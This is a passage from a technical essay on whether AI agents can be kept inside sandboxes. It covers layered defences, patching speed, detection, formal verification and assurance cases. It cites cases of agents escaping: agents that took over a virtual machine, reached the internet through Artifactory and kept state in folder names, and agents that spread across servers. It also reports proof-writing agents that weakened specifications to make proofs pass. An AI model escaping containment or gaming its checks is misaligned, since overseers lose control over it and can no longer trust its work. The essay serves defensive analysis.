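The best-known experiment on independence concerned reliability rather than security. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the idea that separately written versions of a program, running side by side, would rarely make the same mistake.

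Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a carefully checked reference program.

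The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst gave wrong results on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If their failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half the faults affected more than one program. Some students forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gave wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification caused either mistake. Shared teachers didn't seem to explain the common faults either, since every common fault in the preliminary analysis appeared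 at both universities.

The same data also show that a second version was worth having. An average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while an average pair failed together on about 13. That is about 36 times as many joint failures as would be expected if the programs failed independently, but less than a fiftieth as many failures as one program had alone.

This improvement doesn't carry over directly to sandboxes, because the experiment used random inputs. A random test will rarely hit one of those 13 inputs, but an attacker deliberately looks for them. The programs were also short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson said the result might not extend to other applications. Some supporters of the method disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

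Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents as the programmers. They generated 69 versions in Pascal, Python and Rust, of which 48 passed the acceptance test. At least two of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Shape of Code counted almost the same number of joint failures within each language (424 to 426), so using different languages apparently didn't help much.

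When Ron and colleagues took a majority vote among three versions, the average number of failures still fell from 387 to 131, and 68% of the possible trios never failed. An owner who asks several AI agents to write separate security layers should therefore expect some benefit, but also some shared mistakes.

### Why some attackers get through everything

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained why separately written programs fail together. Let θ(x) be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input x. Two programmers picked at random both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance of a joint failure is

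mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

If two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would be only (mean of θ)². Their failures are therefore independent only if the variance of θ is zero, meaning that every input is equally hard. In practice some inputs are harder than others, and the programs tend to fail together on the hard ones even if their programmers work separately.

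Eckhardt and Lee worked through an example in which the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If versions of the program failed independently, a majority vote among five of them would bring the failure rate below one in a billion. When some inputs are harder than others, to the degree they assumed, reaching that rate would take 17 versions. They had no measurements of how difficulty really varies, so the 17 is only an illustration.

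The same formula works if x is an attacker instead of an input. Suppose nine attackers in ten are amateurs with a 1% chance of breaking each layer, and the tenth is an expert with a 91% chance. Averaged over attackers, each layer fails 10% of the time, as in the first example. Even if the two layers fail independently against any given attacker, both fail 8.3% of the time instead of 1%. The second layer cuts an amateur's chance from 1% to 0.01%, but an expert's only from 91% to 83%.

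AI models may be like this expert. The flaws published on Anthropic's dashboard include memory errors in the Linux kernel and in Firecracker, and a flaw in runc that lets a container image write to the host's files. An owner might well use all three as successive layers. These findings show that the same searcher can make progress against each layer, but not that a model could break through all three, because finding a flaw is easier than exploiting it.

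### Making layers fail differently

In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (2004), Littlewood and Strigini argued that these models apply to deliberate attacks. An attacker may know what they are doing, but the system's owner doesn't know who will attack or which flaws they will be able to exploit, so probability is the right way to describe the owner's uncertainty.

They describe three ways to make layers differ. Designers can keep the layers' developers and components apart and hope that the layers fail nearly independently. They can also force differences, for example by requiring different algorithms. The most ambitious approach is to make each layer strongest against the attacks most likely to get past the others. If two layers each fail against 10% of attacks and those attacks don't overlap, no attack gets past both, whereas 1% would get past two independent layers.

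A second memory-safe program behind a first one adds little protection against an attacker who exploits mistakes in access rules. A simple network block that doesn't depend on either program's rules might add much more. For example, after an agent took over its virtual machine, OpenAI's network controls still blocked it from connecting directly to the internet, but they didn't block the route through Artifactory.

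Testing can also make layers more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may reduce the differences between versions. If an owner searches every layer with the same AI model, the flaws left in all of them will be ones that model tends to miss. An attacker with a different model might then find several of these flaws at once. Using different tools on different layers would reduce this risk, though searching every layer with every available tool is better if the owner has the resources.

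### What Firefox's layers stopped

Firefox is good evidence that layers still work against strong attackers. An attacker who takes over the process that runs a web page then has to escape from it, and may also have to defeat protections in the operating system. One of these, address space layout randomisation, puts code and data at unpredictable places in memory, so the attacker often needs another flaw to find them.

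Mozilla's records of its AI searches include failed attempts, which most security statistics leave out. Without a record of failures, it is hard to tell whether a defence worked. Every recorded attempt to escape the sandbox by tampering with prototypes failed because Mozilla had already made them unchangeable. Mozilla hasn't published how many such attempts there were, and the same searches did find other ways out.

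Mozilla changed the design, which removed known and unknown prototype flaws together. Fixing each flaw as researchers reported it would have left the unreported ones, including any that an attacker was keeping secret.

A change of this sort also lasts longer than a single campaign of fixes. In the earlier example, developers add 200 flaws a year and searchers remove half the existing ones per year, so Firefox settles at 400 flaws. A campaign that fixes an extra 100 lowers the total to 300, but new flaws then push it back up, closing half the gap in about 17 months. A design change that removes a class making up a quarter of both old and new flaws also lowers the total to 300, and the total stays there.

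Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) suggests using AI models to rebuild old programs in memory-safe languages. How much this helps depends on how common memory-safety flaws are in each program. It could remove most of the dangerous flaws from some programs but only a small share from others, such as curl, by Stenberg's estimate.

### A model of patching

Suppose an attacker gains λ usable flaws a year, and each stays usable for L years on average. At any moment they will have λL usable flaws on average. If the flaws arrive at random, the chance that the attacker has at least one right now is

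1 − exp(−λL).

| How long each flaw stays usable | 2 new flaws a year | 20 new flaws a year |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 86% | Almost 100% |
| Three months | 39% | 99% |
| One month | 15% | 81% |
| One week | 4% | 32% |
| One day | 0.5% | 5% |

λ and L affect protection only through their product, so if AI lets the attacker find flaws ten times as fast, the defender has to close them ten times as fast to keep the same protection.

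Quick patching works especially well in combination with layers. If an attacker needs a flaw in each of two independent layers and gets two new ones a year for each, they have usable flaws in both 15% of the time when each flaw stays usable for three months, but only 0.14% of the time when each lasts a week. The gain is smaller if the same overworked administrator patches both layers, because both will tend to be out of date at the same time.

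L is the time a defender takes to learn of the flaw, plus the time developers take to release a patch, plus the time the owner takes to install it. For a secret flaw, the first part can be far longer than the other two. At RAND's loss rate of 5.7% a year, a secret flaw would last about 17 years on average. An attacker who finds one such flaw every ten years would have at least one ready 83% of the time, and cutting installation time from three months to a week would make almost no difference. More searching by defenders, or removing whole classes of flaws, would help against this attacker.

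### How fast attackers and defenders move

A published flaw is dangerous from when an attacker has a working exploit until the owner installs the patch. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found that attackers took five days on average to exploit the flaws it studied from 2023, down from 32 days in 2021 and 2022. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days to patch half the flaws on a US government list of flaws known to be exploited.

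These figures predate the AI models of 2026, which can work faster. Mythos Preview turned known kernel flaws into a working exploit in under a day. The table shows how that speed would affect an attacker who gains exploits for two relevant published flaws a year.

| Owner installs the patch after | Exploit takes 5 days | Exploit takes 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 55 days | 24% | 26% |
| 7 days | 1% | 3% |

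Faster exploits make little difference to an owner who takes 55 days to patch, because the attacker already had plenty of time. They triple the risk for an owner who patches in a week, though that owner is still much safer than the slower one. Claude Cowork users whose virtual machines lacked a kernel fix had been exposed for about five weeks when Accomplish AI announced its findings.

Attackers sometimes move faster than any normal patching schedule. VulnCheck's figures for early 2025 covered 159 flaws that attackers were known to have used, 28.3% of them within 24 hours of disclosure. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, reports the same percentage for CVEs in general, which can't be right, since it would mean more than 26,000 exploited flaws in 2026 so far. Some of the flaws in VulnCheck's figures were presumably zero-days, which attackers were already exploiting before the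 flaws were disclosed. An owner who installs patches within a week is too late for a flaw like this, and may do better to switch off the affected feature until the patch arrives.

Owners also need to know which patches are urgent. The Cloud Security Alliance says that CVE submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that the US National Vulnerability Database now adds detailed information only for the riskiest ones. Automated tools that use this information to rank patches will therefore lack it for the rest.

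### The backlog from Project Glasswing

Users also can't install a patch until someone has written it. AI models now find flaws in open-source software much faster than maintainers fix them, as a comparison of Anthropic's dashboard with its text from May shows.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
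| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of unpatched flaws tripled even though the share patched doubled. Over these 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three patches a day. At that patching rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if nobody reported another flaw.

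The real backlog of dangerous flaws is smaller than 4,458. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some are false positives, and many others will be minor bugs like those it sent to curl. Anthropic also misses some patches that maintainers release unannounced. According to *About this dashboard* (2026), the May and November totals aren't perfectly comparable, because Anthropic later found that many reports were duplicates and stopped counting them.

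Maintainers had also patched few of the serious flaws. By 22 May, they had patched 75 of the 530 reported flaws rated high or critical, or 14%. Anthropic said such flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably covers only flaws that already had a patch. In a programme less than two months old, those had to be the ones patched quickly. Many of the other flaws had been reported only recently, but several maintainers also said they were short of people, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws of high or critical severity.

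In June, Garrity estimated in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to get through its candidate flaws at its early pace. Garrity works for the data vendor VulnCheck, but the estimate was, if anything, too short, because Anthropic has since reported flaws slightly more slowly and its list of candidates has grown from 23,019 to 37,966.

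Attackers can independently find a flaw while it waits in a queue. Garrity found several cases in which a patch seems to have come out before Anthropic reported the flaw, which suggests that someone else had already found it. In one case, the security company AISLE found an OpenSSL flaw and supplied the fix well before Anthropic's report.

Companies that fix their own code can move much faster. Anthropic says that in the three weeks after it released Claude Security, a tool that scans code and proposes fixes, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, or about 100 a day. No outside party has checked the number or how serious the flaws were. Anthropic attributes the faster pace largely to companies working on their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. A patch in the original project also protects nobody until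 people install it, and the dashboard doesn't measure installation.

### Detection and short-lived sandboxes

When a layer fails and no patch is available, the owner can still limit what the attacker does next. Suppose an attacker who has escaped needs τ hours to reach something valuable, and the owner takes D hours on average to notice and stop them. If the owner's response time follows an exponential distribution, the attacker reaches the target before being stopped with probability exp(−τ/D).

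The agents at Hugging Face needed up to 13 hours to spread from one server to several groups of machines. If a defender takes six hours on average to stop an attack, an attacker who needs 13 hours will succeed about 11% of the time. If the defender takes eleven days, the attacker will succeed 95% of the time. Eleven days is roughly the time between the agents reaching the internet and OpenAI stopping the evaluation.

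Detection is much less useful for protecting small secrets. If an attacker needs one minute to copy a password and the defender needs an hour to respond, the attacker will succeed first 98% of the time. The owner can then only limit the damage, either by replacing the password or by using passwords that expire quickly.

Monitoring software can have flaws too. Anthropic's dashboard lists several high-severity memory errors in ClamAV, an antivirus scanner, and Suricata, a program that watches networks for attacks. Both have to read data that an attacker may have written, so they add to the attack surface. An owner can reduce this risk by running the monitor in its own sandbox, with only the access it needs.

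Replacing a sandbox with a fresh copy after each task also limits the attacker's time. In the earlier example of a three-step escape, an attacker who loses all progress at every restart needs thousands of times as many attempts as one who keeps it. But this doesn't hold if the attacker can save information elsewhere, as OpenAI's agents did in Artifactory's folder names.

Neither measure will stop an attacker whose exploit works the first time and takes only a few seconds. A fresh copy of the sandbox also has the same flaws as the old one, so the attacker can escape again until someone fixes them.

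## Can isolation be proved correct?

**Formal verification** gives stronger evidence than testing. Someone writes a mathematical proof that a piece of code never breaks a stated rule, whatever an attacker does, and a computer checks every step. Researchers have done this for several small kernels. Each proof depends on assumptions about what it leaves out, and an attacker can look for a false one.

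### Two programs and four pages

A proof of isolation starts with a precise statement of the property to be proved and a formal model that defines exactly what each operation of the code does. A small program called a proof checker then confirms that each step follows by the rules of logic, so nobody has to trust the person who wrote the proof.

Suppose a tiny kernel runs programs A and B on a machine with four pages of memory. It keeps this table of which program may use which page:

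| | Page 1 | Page 2 | Page 3 | Page 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| B | No | No | Yes | No |

Each of the two programs can read or write its own pages, give a page back, or ask for a free one. The owner wants integrity, meaning that neither program can change the other's pages.

The proof uses an invariant, a statement that stays true however the programs behave. The invariant here is that no page has "yes" in both rows. It holds in the table above. Reading and writing don't change the table, giving a page back removes a "yes", and asking for a page adds one only where both rows have "no". The invariant therefore holds after any number of requests. The kernel lets a program write to a page only if the program's own row has "yes" for that page, so neither program can ever write to the other's pages.

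If each page holds 4,096 bytes, the memory has 2^131,072 possible contents. The proof covers them all without listing any, because the argument doesn't depend on what the pages contain. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent such a proof, since it rules out only a single method that works for every program. If the programmer had forgotten to check that a page was free, the proof would have failed at that step, showing where the bug was.

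Integrity isn't enough to protect a secret. B might write a password on page 3 and give the page back, after which A asks for a page and receives page 3 with the password still on it. A has changed nothing of B's, so the integrity proof still holds. Confidentiality needs a separate property, which compares two possible states of the machine. Write s ~ t if A can't tell states s and t apart by looking at its own row and its own pages. The property is

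if s ~ t before a step, then s′ ~ t′ after it,

where s′ and t′ are the states that the same step produces. If s and t differ only in the password left on the free page, A can tell them apart once it receives that page, so the property fails.

Clearing each page before handing it out stops this leak, but the property still fails. A's request fails if B has taken the last free page, so B can signal to A by taking or leaving that page, much as Lampson's service signalled by opening and closing a file. To prevent this, the kernel has to give each program its own supply of free pages. B might still signal through how long an operation takes, and the proof would not rule this out because the model does not include time.

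### What the seL4 proofs cover

The best-known verified kernel is seL4, a microkernel. It controls memory and messages between programs but leaves file systems, network code and most device drivers to ordinary programs. Trustworthy Systems, the Australian research group that developed seL4, says it has about 12,000 lines of C plus some assembly code. The Linux kernel has about 40 million lines.

The group completed the central proof in 2009. It shows that the C code can do only what an abstract specification allows, a relation called **refinement**. The specification is a shorter description of what each system call should do, and its simplest version had about 3,000 lines, according to He, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*. The specification never allows a write past the end of a buffer, so the proof rules out such writes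 in the C code.

The researchers then proved that the kernel enforces integrity and confidentiality. To use a page or send a message, a program needs a capability, a token that the kernel tracks. Capabilities correspond to the "yes" entries in the toy table. On some processors, automatic tools also prove that the compiled machine code matches the C code, so the owner doesn't have to trust the compiler.

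The table combines information from seL4's *Verified Configurations*, Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* and the more recent *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*. Even for these processors, the proofs apply only to particular kernel settings.

| Processor | C code meets specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Machine code matches C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
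| 32-bit Arm with hypervisor mode | Yes | No | Not listed |
| 64-bit Arm with hypervisor mode | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes, except a shortcut for common calls | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes, except a shortcut for common calls | No | Not listed |

Most cloud servers use x86 processors, where seL4 has the weakest proofs. seL4's developers noted in an older list of caveats that the x86 proof covers the kernel without VT-x, Intel's hardware support for virtual machines, and VT-d, which limits the memory a device can reach. Isolating virtual machines on an ordinary server would require both. The proofs also cover only a single processor core. In 2024, seL4's developers counted 18 of 32 configurations as verified and listed multicore systems among their plans.

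The original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, according to *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). That is 23 lines of proof per line of code, and about 435 lines of code per person-year. At the same rate, the Linux kernel would take 92,000 person-years, and more if large programs are harder to verify per line than small ones. New features and processors also need new proofs, and the total for seL4 had passed a million lines by 2022, according to *The seL4 Verification Journey* (Andronick, 2022).

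### What the seL4 proofs assume

seL4's developers publish the assumptions behind their proofs in *What the Proofs Assume*. The assumptions that matter most for a sandbox are those about things a confined program can influence while it runs.

| Assumption | Could a confined program take advantage if it is false? |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of Arm assembly code are correct | Yes, because system calls pass through some of them |
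| About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a good state | Only indirectly, because they finish before the program starts |
| The kernel manages caches and address translation correctly | Yes |
| No device overwrites the kernel's memory | Yes, if the program controls such a device or its driver |
| The processor behaves as the model says | Yes |
| The model includes every channel that can leak information (for confidentiality only) | Yes, by measuring time |

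The assumption about devices is easy to break in an ordinary computer. Disks and network cards usually read and write memory directly, bypassing the processor's checks. A hardware unit can restrict them, but none of seL4's verified configurations covers its use. The proof of confidentiality presented by NICTA (2013), the Australian research centre behind the project, requires direct memory access to be off and devices to send no interrupts. If an owner turns these features on for speed, the system may still be secure, but the proof no longer applies to it.

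The developers know that the last assumption in the table is false, so their proof of confidentiality doesn't cover timing. They consider errors in the proof checker much less likely than errors in the assumptions, which seems right because such checkers are small and heavily used.

A configuration mistake can undermine isolation even when every assumption holds. Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, warns users that downloading seL4 doesn't give them a verified kernel, and that a verified kernel doesn't by itself isolate the parts of a system. If the designer gives two programs a capability for the same memory page, the kernel will correctly let them share it. A verified kernel would also have allowed Claude Cowork's writable connection to the Mac's files, because that connection was part of the configuration.

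### Verified parts of ordinary sandboxes

Few owners can replace Linux with a microkernel. Some researchers have instead separated out the small part of an existing system that enforces isolation and proved that part correct.

SeKVM, from Columbia University, is a version of Linux's KVM hypervisor for Arm processors with a proof that it isolates virtual machines. A small core of the hypervisor controls which memory each virtual machine can use, and the proof assumes that the rest of Linux may be hostile. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) note in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* that the proof covers several processor cores running at once.

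SeKVM has been proved to protect virtual machines from each other and from the host. In the running example, though, the secret is a file on the host, which the proof doesn't cover, so a guest that took over QEMU could still read it. The owner would have to move the file into a second virtual machine to benefit from the proof.

Google's pKVM, used on Android phones, has a similar design but no complete proof. Researchers at the University of Cambridge wrote a precise specification that runs alongside pKVM during tests and reports any difference in behaviour. This catches errors that don't cause a crash, but only for the inputs tested.

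WebAssembly is a more promising target because its basic guarantee is simply that a program can access only its own block of memory. The tool VeriWasm checks the machine code after compilation, so the owner can rely on the checker instead of the much larger compiler. Its developers proved that its method is sound. Others have built a verified compiler, vWasm, and a runtime, WaVe, which uses automated proofs to check the functions that give a program access to files and the network. An owner needs all these parts to work together.

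Amazon checks parts of Firecracker with Kani, a tool that tests a property for every possible input to a piece of Rust code, usually up to a limit on size or loop repetitions. The checks cover the code that limits how fast a guest can use its devices and some of the code that handles its requests. They revealed a rounding error that let a guest slightly exceed its speed limit. The checks are useful evidence about those functions, but they don't cover most of Firecracker or the Linux kernel beneath it.

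### Bugs in verified software

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes a search for bugs in three verified programs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data consistent across several computers. The researchers read the code, fed the programs faulty network traffic, and spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the verified protocols.

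| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and clients | 11 | A client could hide an extra command inside a request |
| Verification tools | 3 | The tool could accept an incorrect program as verified |
| Specifications | 2 | The stated property allowed the same request to take effect twice |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

The proofs worked in that the researchers found no protocol mistakes, which are common in unverified systems. Nearly all the bugs were in a few hundred lines of code at the edges of the systems. For example, Verdi's connecting code assumed that one call to the operating system would return a client's whole message, so the server crashed when only part of a message arrived.

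These were research prototypes, and 16 bugs are too few to give a general rate. The pattern is still a concern for sandboxes, because an attacker inside one chooses what to send across this kind of boundary. It also shows that testing is most useful on the unproved parts. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests for only those parts, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

CompCert, a verified compiler for C, has a similar record. It took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of proof, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). In 2011, Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and found more than 325 bugs. They found errors in the parts of CompCert that the proof didn't cover, but after six years of processor time they had found no bugs in the verified core that made it produce wrong code. This is stronger evidence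 than a clean test record usually is, because the same method found hundreds of bugs in other compilers. It isn't evidence that a sandbox compiled with CompCert is correct, since the compiler will faithfully translate any mistakes in the sandbox's own code.

A proof can also establish the wrong property. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) reports that nobody has yet proved that seL4's abstract specification matches what programmers read in the reference manual. The gap between the two is widest for system calls that wait for another program, because other programs may enter the kernel any number of times before the call returns. Sison's group has nearly finished proofs for some of these cases.

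### Proving that timing doesn't leak

Spectre and a related processor flaw, Meltdown, broke assumptions behind proofs of confidentiality. In a typical model, the processor blocks a forbidden read, so the program gets no information. On processors vulnerable to Meltdown, a program could use the forbidden data briefly before the block took effect, and the data left traces in the cache. The theorems were still valid for the modeled processor, but the vulnerable processors did not match that model. Proofs of integrity were less affected, because these attacks only read memory.

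**Time protection** is an attempt to close such channels in the kernel. Researchers working on seL4 proposed that programs should never share hardware that one of them can use to affect another's speed. As Sison describes it, the kernel can achieve this in two ways:

- **Divide it.** The large caches assign data to different areas according to its address, so the kernel can give each program addresses that use separate areas.
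- **Reset it between programs.** The small caches and the processor's stored guesses are too small to divide, so the kernel clears them when it switches programs.

Clearing takes longer when a program has left more behind. If a switch takes between 5 and 20 microseconds depending on what A did, B could learn about A by measuring the delay. The kernel therefore has to make every switch take the full 20 microseconds.

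In tests, this approach worked where the hardware supported it, but the x86 and Arm processors tested had no way to clear some of the stored state. Sison's group and ETH Zurich have since added the missing features to an experimental RISC-V processor, including one instruction that clears all the state inside a core and waits for a fixed time. The proof that seL4 provides time protection is still in progress. Someone renting an ordinary server can't benefit from time protection yet, and dividing the caches will waste some cache space.

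### Proofs written by AI agents

Proving software correct became much easier in 2026. Kaashoek and Zeldovich, of MIT, used Anthropic's Claude Code to verify xv6, a small Unix-like kernel for teaching. xv6 was not designed for verification, and they changed little in it apart from fixing bugs.

| | seL4, original proof | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
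| Proof | About 200,000 lines | About 1.6 million lines |
| Effort | About 20 person-years | Two researchers and AI agents, 102 days |
| Processor cores | One | Eight |
| Start-up code | Assumed correct | Proved |
| Confidentiality | Proved later | Not proved |

The agents cost less than $3,000 in subscriptions, plus rented computers to run the proofs. The two researchers spent at most just over half a person-year, assuming both worked every day. The comparison with seL4 isn't quite fair, because seL4's developers had to invent many of the methods, and the low price partly reflects flat-rate subscriptions. But the xv6 proof also covers much that the original seL4 proof left out, including a file system, devices that write directly to memory, and the machine code.

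One result is that no ordinary program can corrupt the kernel's memory. The work uncovered ten bugs in the kernel and one in a program that runs on it. One of the kernel bugs let the processor run leftover instructions from an earlier program.

AI agents also make proofs easier to maintain. Any change to xv6 moves addresses in the compiled kernel and breaks many proofs, but agents repaired them in a median of 35 minutes. The slowest of 25 measured repairs took 12.2 hours. If repairs took no longer for a much larger program such as Chrome, agents could keep up even with its two security releases a week.

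The checker stops the agents from cheating on the steps of a proof, but they can still prove the wrong thing. Early in the project, agents sometimes weakened a specification to make its proof easier. Later, the researchers discovered that a theorem about recovering files after a crash was worthless because it assumed that the computer started with a fresh disk every time. An agent had recorded this assumption in a long design document, which the researchers hadn't read in full.

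To understand the final theorem about xv6's behaviour, a reader has to understand 4,627 lines of definitions as well as the model of the processor. The definitions are more than two thirds as long as the kernel. About 3,000 of those lines describe the memory and devices. Other projects could reuse them, but people or tests still have to check that they match real hardware. The researchers ran 77 tests and found 35 differences between their model and three reference machines. One difference was that their model disk carried out requests in order, while the simulated disk they compared it with could reorder them.

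Other results from 2026 support the same conclusion but are less complete. Zhang et al. trained a small model that proved 51.67% of 660 important seL4 theorems. He et al. combined a model with conventional proof tools and proved up to 77.6% of another set of seL4 theorems. In both cases, people had already done a large part of the work by stating the theorems and building the definitions around them. Galois likewise found in *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* that Claude Code could complete many complex steps alone but needed an expert to manage it.

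*The Prover Is the Judge* (Vaughan, 2026), a summary of a paper by Tobias Philipp, describes another agent that wrote 77,700 lines of security software, including encryption and secure network protocols, in a language designed for verification. Supervising the agent cost 20 to 40 times less than verification by hand. A tool automatically proved 49,280 conditions, but the proofs did not catch several critical defects.

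These results make verification practical for more code, but *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) reports that it was still too expensive for most production software in May 2026. Firecracker and KVM together had about 170,000 lines of code in 2020, roughly 26 times as many as xv6. If effort grew in proportion to code size, a team like Kaashoek and Zeldovich's would need about seven years to verify them, though several teams could share the work. The real effort could be much higher, because x86 processors are more complicated than the RISC-V model used for xv6, and KVM depends on the rest of the Linux kernel. A project would probably have to separate KVM's core from Linux first, as SeKVM did, and then prove a property that also protects the host.

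## How much confidence can a claim of containment justify?

A system's owner usually wants to know whether a program will stay inside its sandbox. A proof about a hypervisor's core, or a month of failed attacks, is only partial evidence that it will. The owner has to combine several kinds of evidence in an argument, and that argument can be wrong even when all the evidence is correct.

### An assurance case for one month

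An **assurance case** states a claim, the evidence for it and the argument that connects them. A careful one also lists defeaters, which are possibilities that would undermine the argument if true. Safety-critical industries have long used a version called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

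Suppose an owner wants to claim that "this program will not leave this sandbox in the next month". The program is an AI agent that analyses data in a Firecracker virtual machine with no network connection. It delivers its results in one file of numbers. "Leaving" means reading or changing anything outside the virtual machine. A short case might look like this:

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Where the step is weakest |
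|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent can affect the outside only through the simulated devices, the processor and the results file | Review of the design and settings | A connection that nobody listed, like Claude Cowork's writable link to the Mac |
| 2. An attack through the devices or KVM stops at Firecracker or the process sandbox around it | Mostly memory-safe code in Firecracker; 30,000 failed attempts by a strong AI model | One flaw in the host's kernel could defeat both barriers |
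| 3. The processor's timing reveals nothing valuable | No other secrets on the same physical machine | Somebody later runs another job there |
| 4. The results file can't harm the computer that reads it | A short program that accepts only numbers | Somebody opens the file with something else |
| 5. The machine in use matches the one the owner tested | A daily check of versions and settings | A restart changes a setting between checks |
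| 6. No attacker is more skilled than the testers | The owner runs only the model used in the tests | An outsider with a better model hides an exploit in the data |

The claim depends on all six steps being right. If each has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 12%, the sum of the six. This limit holds whether or not the mistakes are independent. A wrong step doesn't always lead to an escape, but it means the owner no longer has a good reason to rule one out.

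Mistakes in step 1 are easy to miss because reviewers can check every connection on a list without noticing that one is missing. Step 6 is hard to support because it is a prediction about other people, which no test of the sandbox can confirm.

### What the Common Criteria certify

The **Common Criteria** are an international standard for evaluating security products. The vendor writes a "security target", which specifies the part of the product under evaluation, the threats it should resist and the assumptions made about its surroundings. A licensed laboratory checks the product against this document, and a national body issues a certificate. The standard defines seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7.

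| Level | What it adds | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Evaluators check that the product works as documented | Basic |
| EAL2 | They see the outline of the design and the vendor's tests | Basic |
| EAL3 | More thorough testing, and controls on how the vendor develops the product | Basic |
| EAL4 | Detailed design and source code | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Design in a structured, "semiformal" notation | Moderate |
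| EAL6 | Mathematical model of the security rules; stricter design | High |
| EAL7 | Mathematical specification and outline design, with proof that they agree | High |

A higher EAL means more thorough checking of the claims in the security target, but those claims may be modest. Windows 2000 received EAL4 in 2002 under a profile based on the assumption that users weren't hostile, and the profile excluded determined, well-funded attackers. The certificate is therefore almost no evidence that the system can confine a hostile program. Even EAL7 doesn't require a proof about the code itself, so seL4's proofs go further on that point.

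Evaluators rate an attack by adding up points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it needs. Suppose an expert needs three months to develop an attack with public information, unlimited access and ordinary equipment. The attack scores 10 points for time and 6 for expertise. The total of 16 counts as moderate, so a product with this flaw could still pass at EAL4. If an AI system cuts the time to a week, the score falls to 7, which is basic, and the same flaw should make the product fail at every level. The product hasn't changed, but its old certificate assumed the attack would take three months.

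### Why testing can't show very low failure rates

Aviation rules have asked for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what testing could contribute to such a claim. Suppose software has run for t₀ hours without failing and the observer knows nothing else about it. On their assumptions, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is

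t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A sandbox that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. To have an even chance of lasting a billion hours, it would first have to run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without a failure.

The formula also applies to the one-month claim. If nothing has escaped from a sandbox under steady attack for a year, the chance of another clean month is 12/13, or 92%. An owner who wants a 99% chance needs 99 clean months. The 3/n bound, discussed earlier under testing, gives similar requirements by different reasoning.

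Finding and fixing flaws during testing helps less than one might hope. In one military control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A bad fix can make the program worse, and the only evidence that the latest fix worked is how long the program has run without failure since. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a widely used safety standard, accepts that testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

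Confidence based on testing assumes that the tests resemble actual use, but an attacker deliberately chooses unusual inputs. Suppose a program fails only when a 64-bit field contains one particular value. At a billion random values a second, a tester would need about 585 years to try as many values as the field can hold, while an attacker who reads the source code may need only one attempt. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. Ordinary users could ignore most of those faults, but an attacker could use a rare one as easily as a common one.

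### Starting from something better than ignorance

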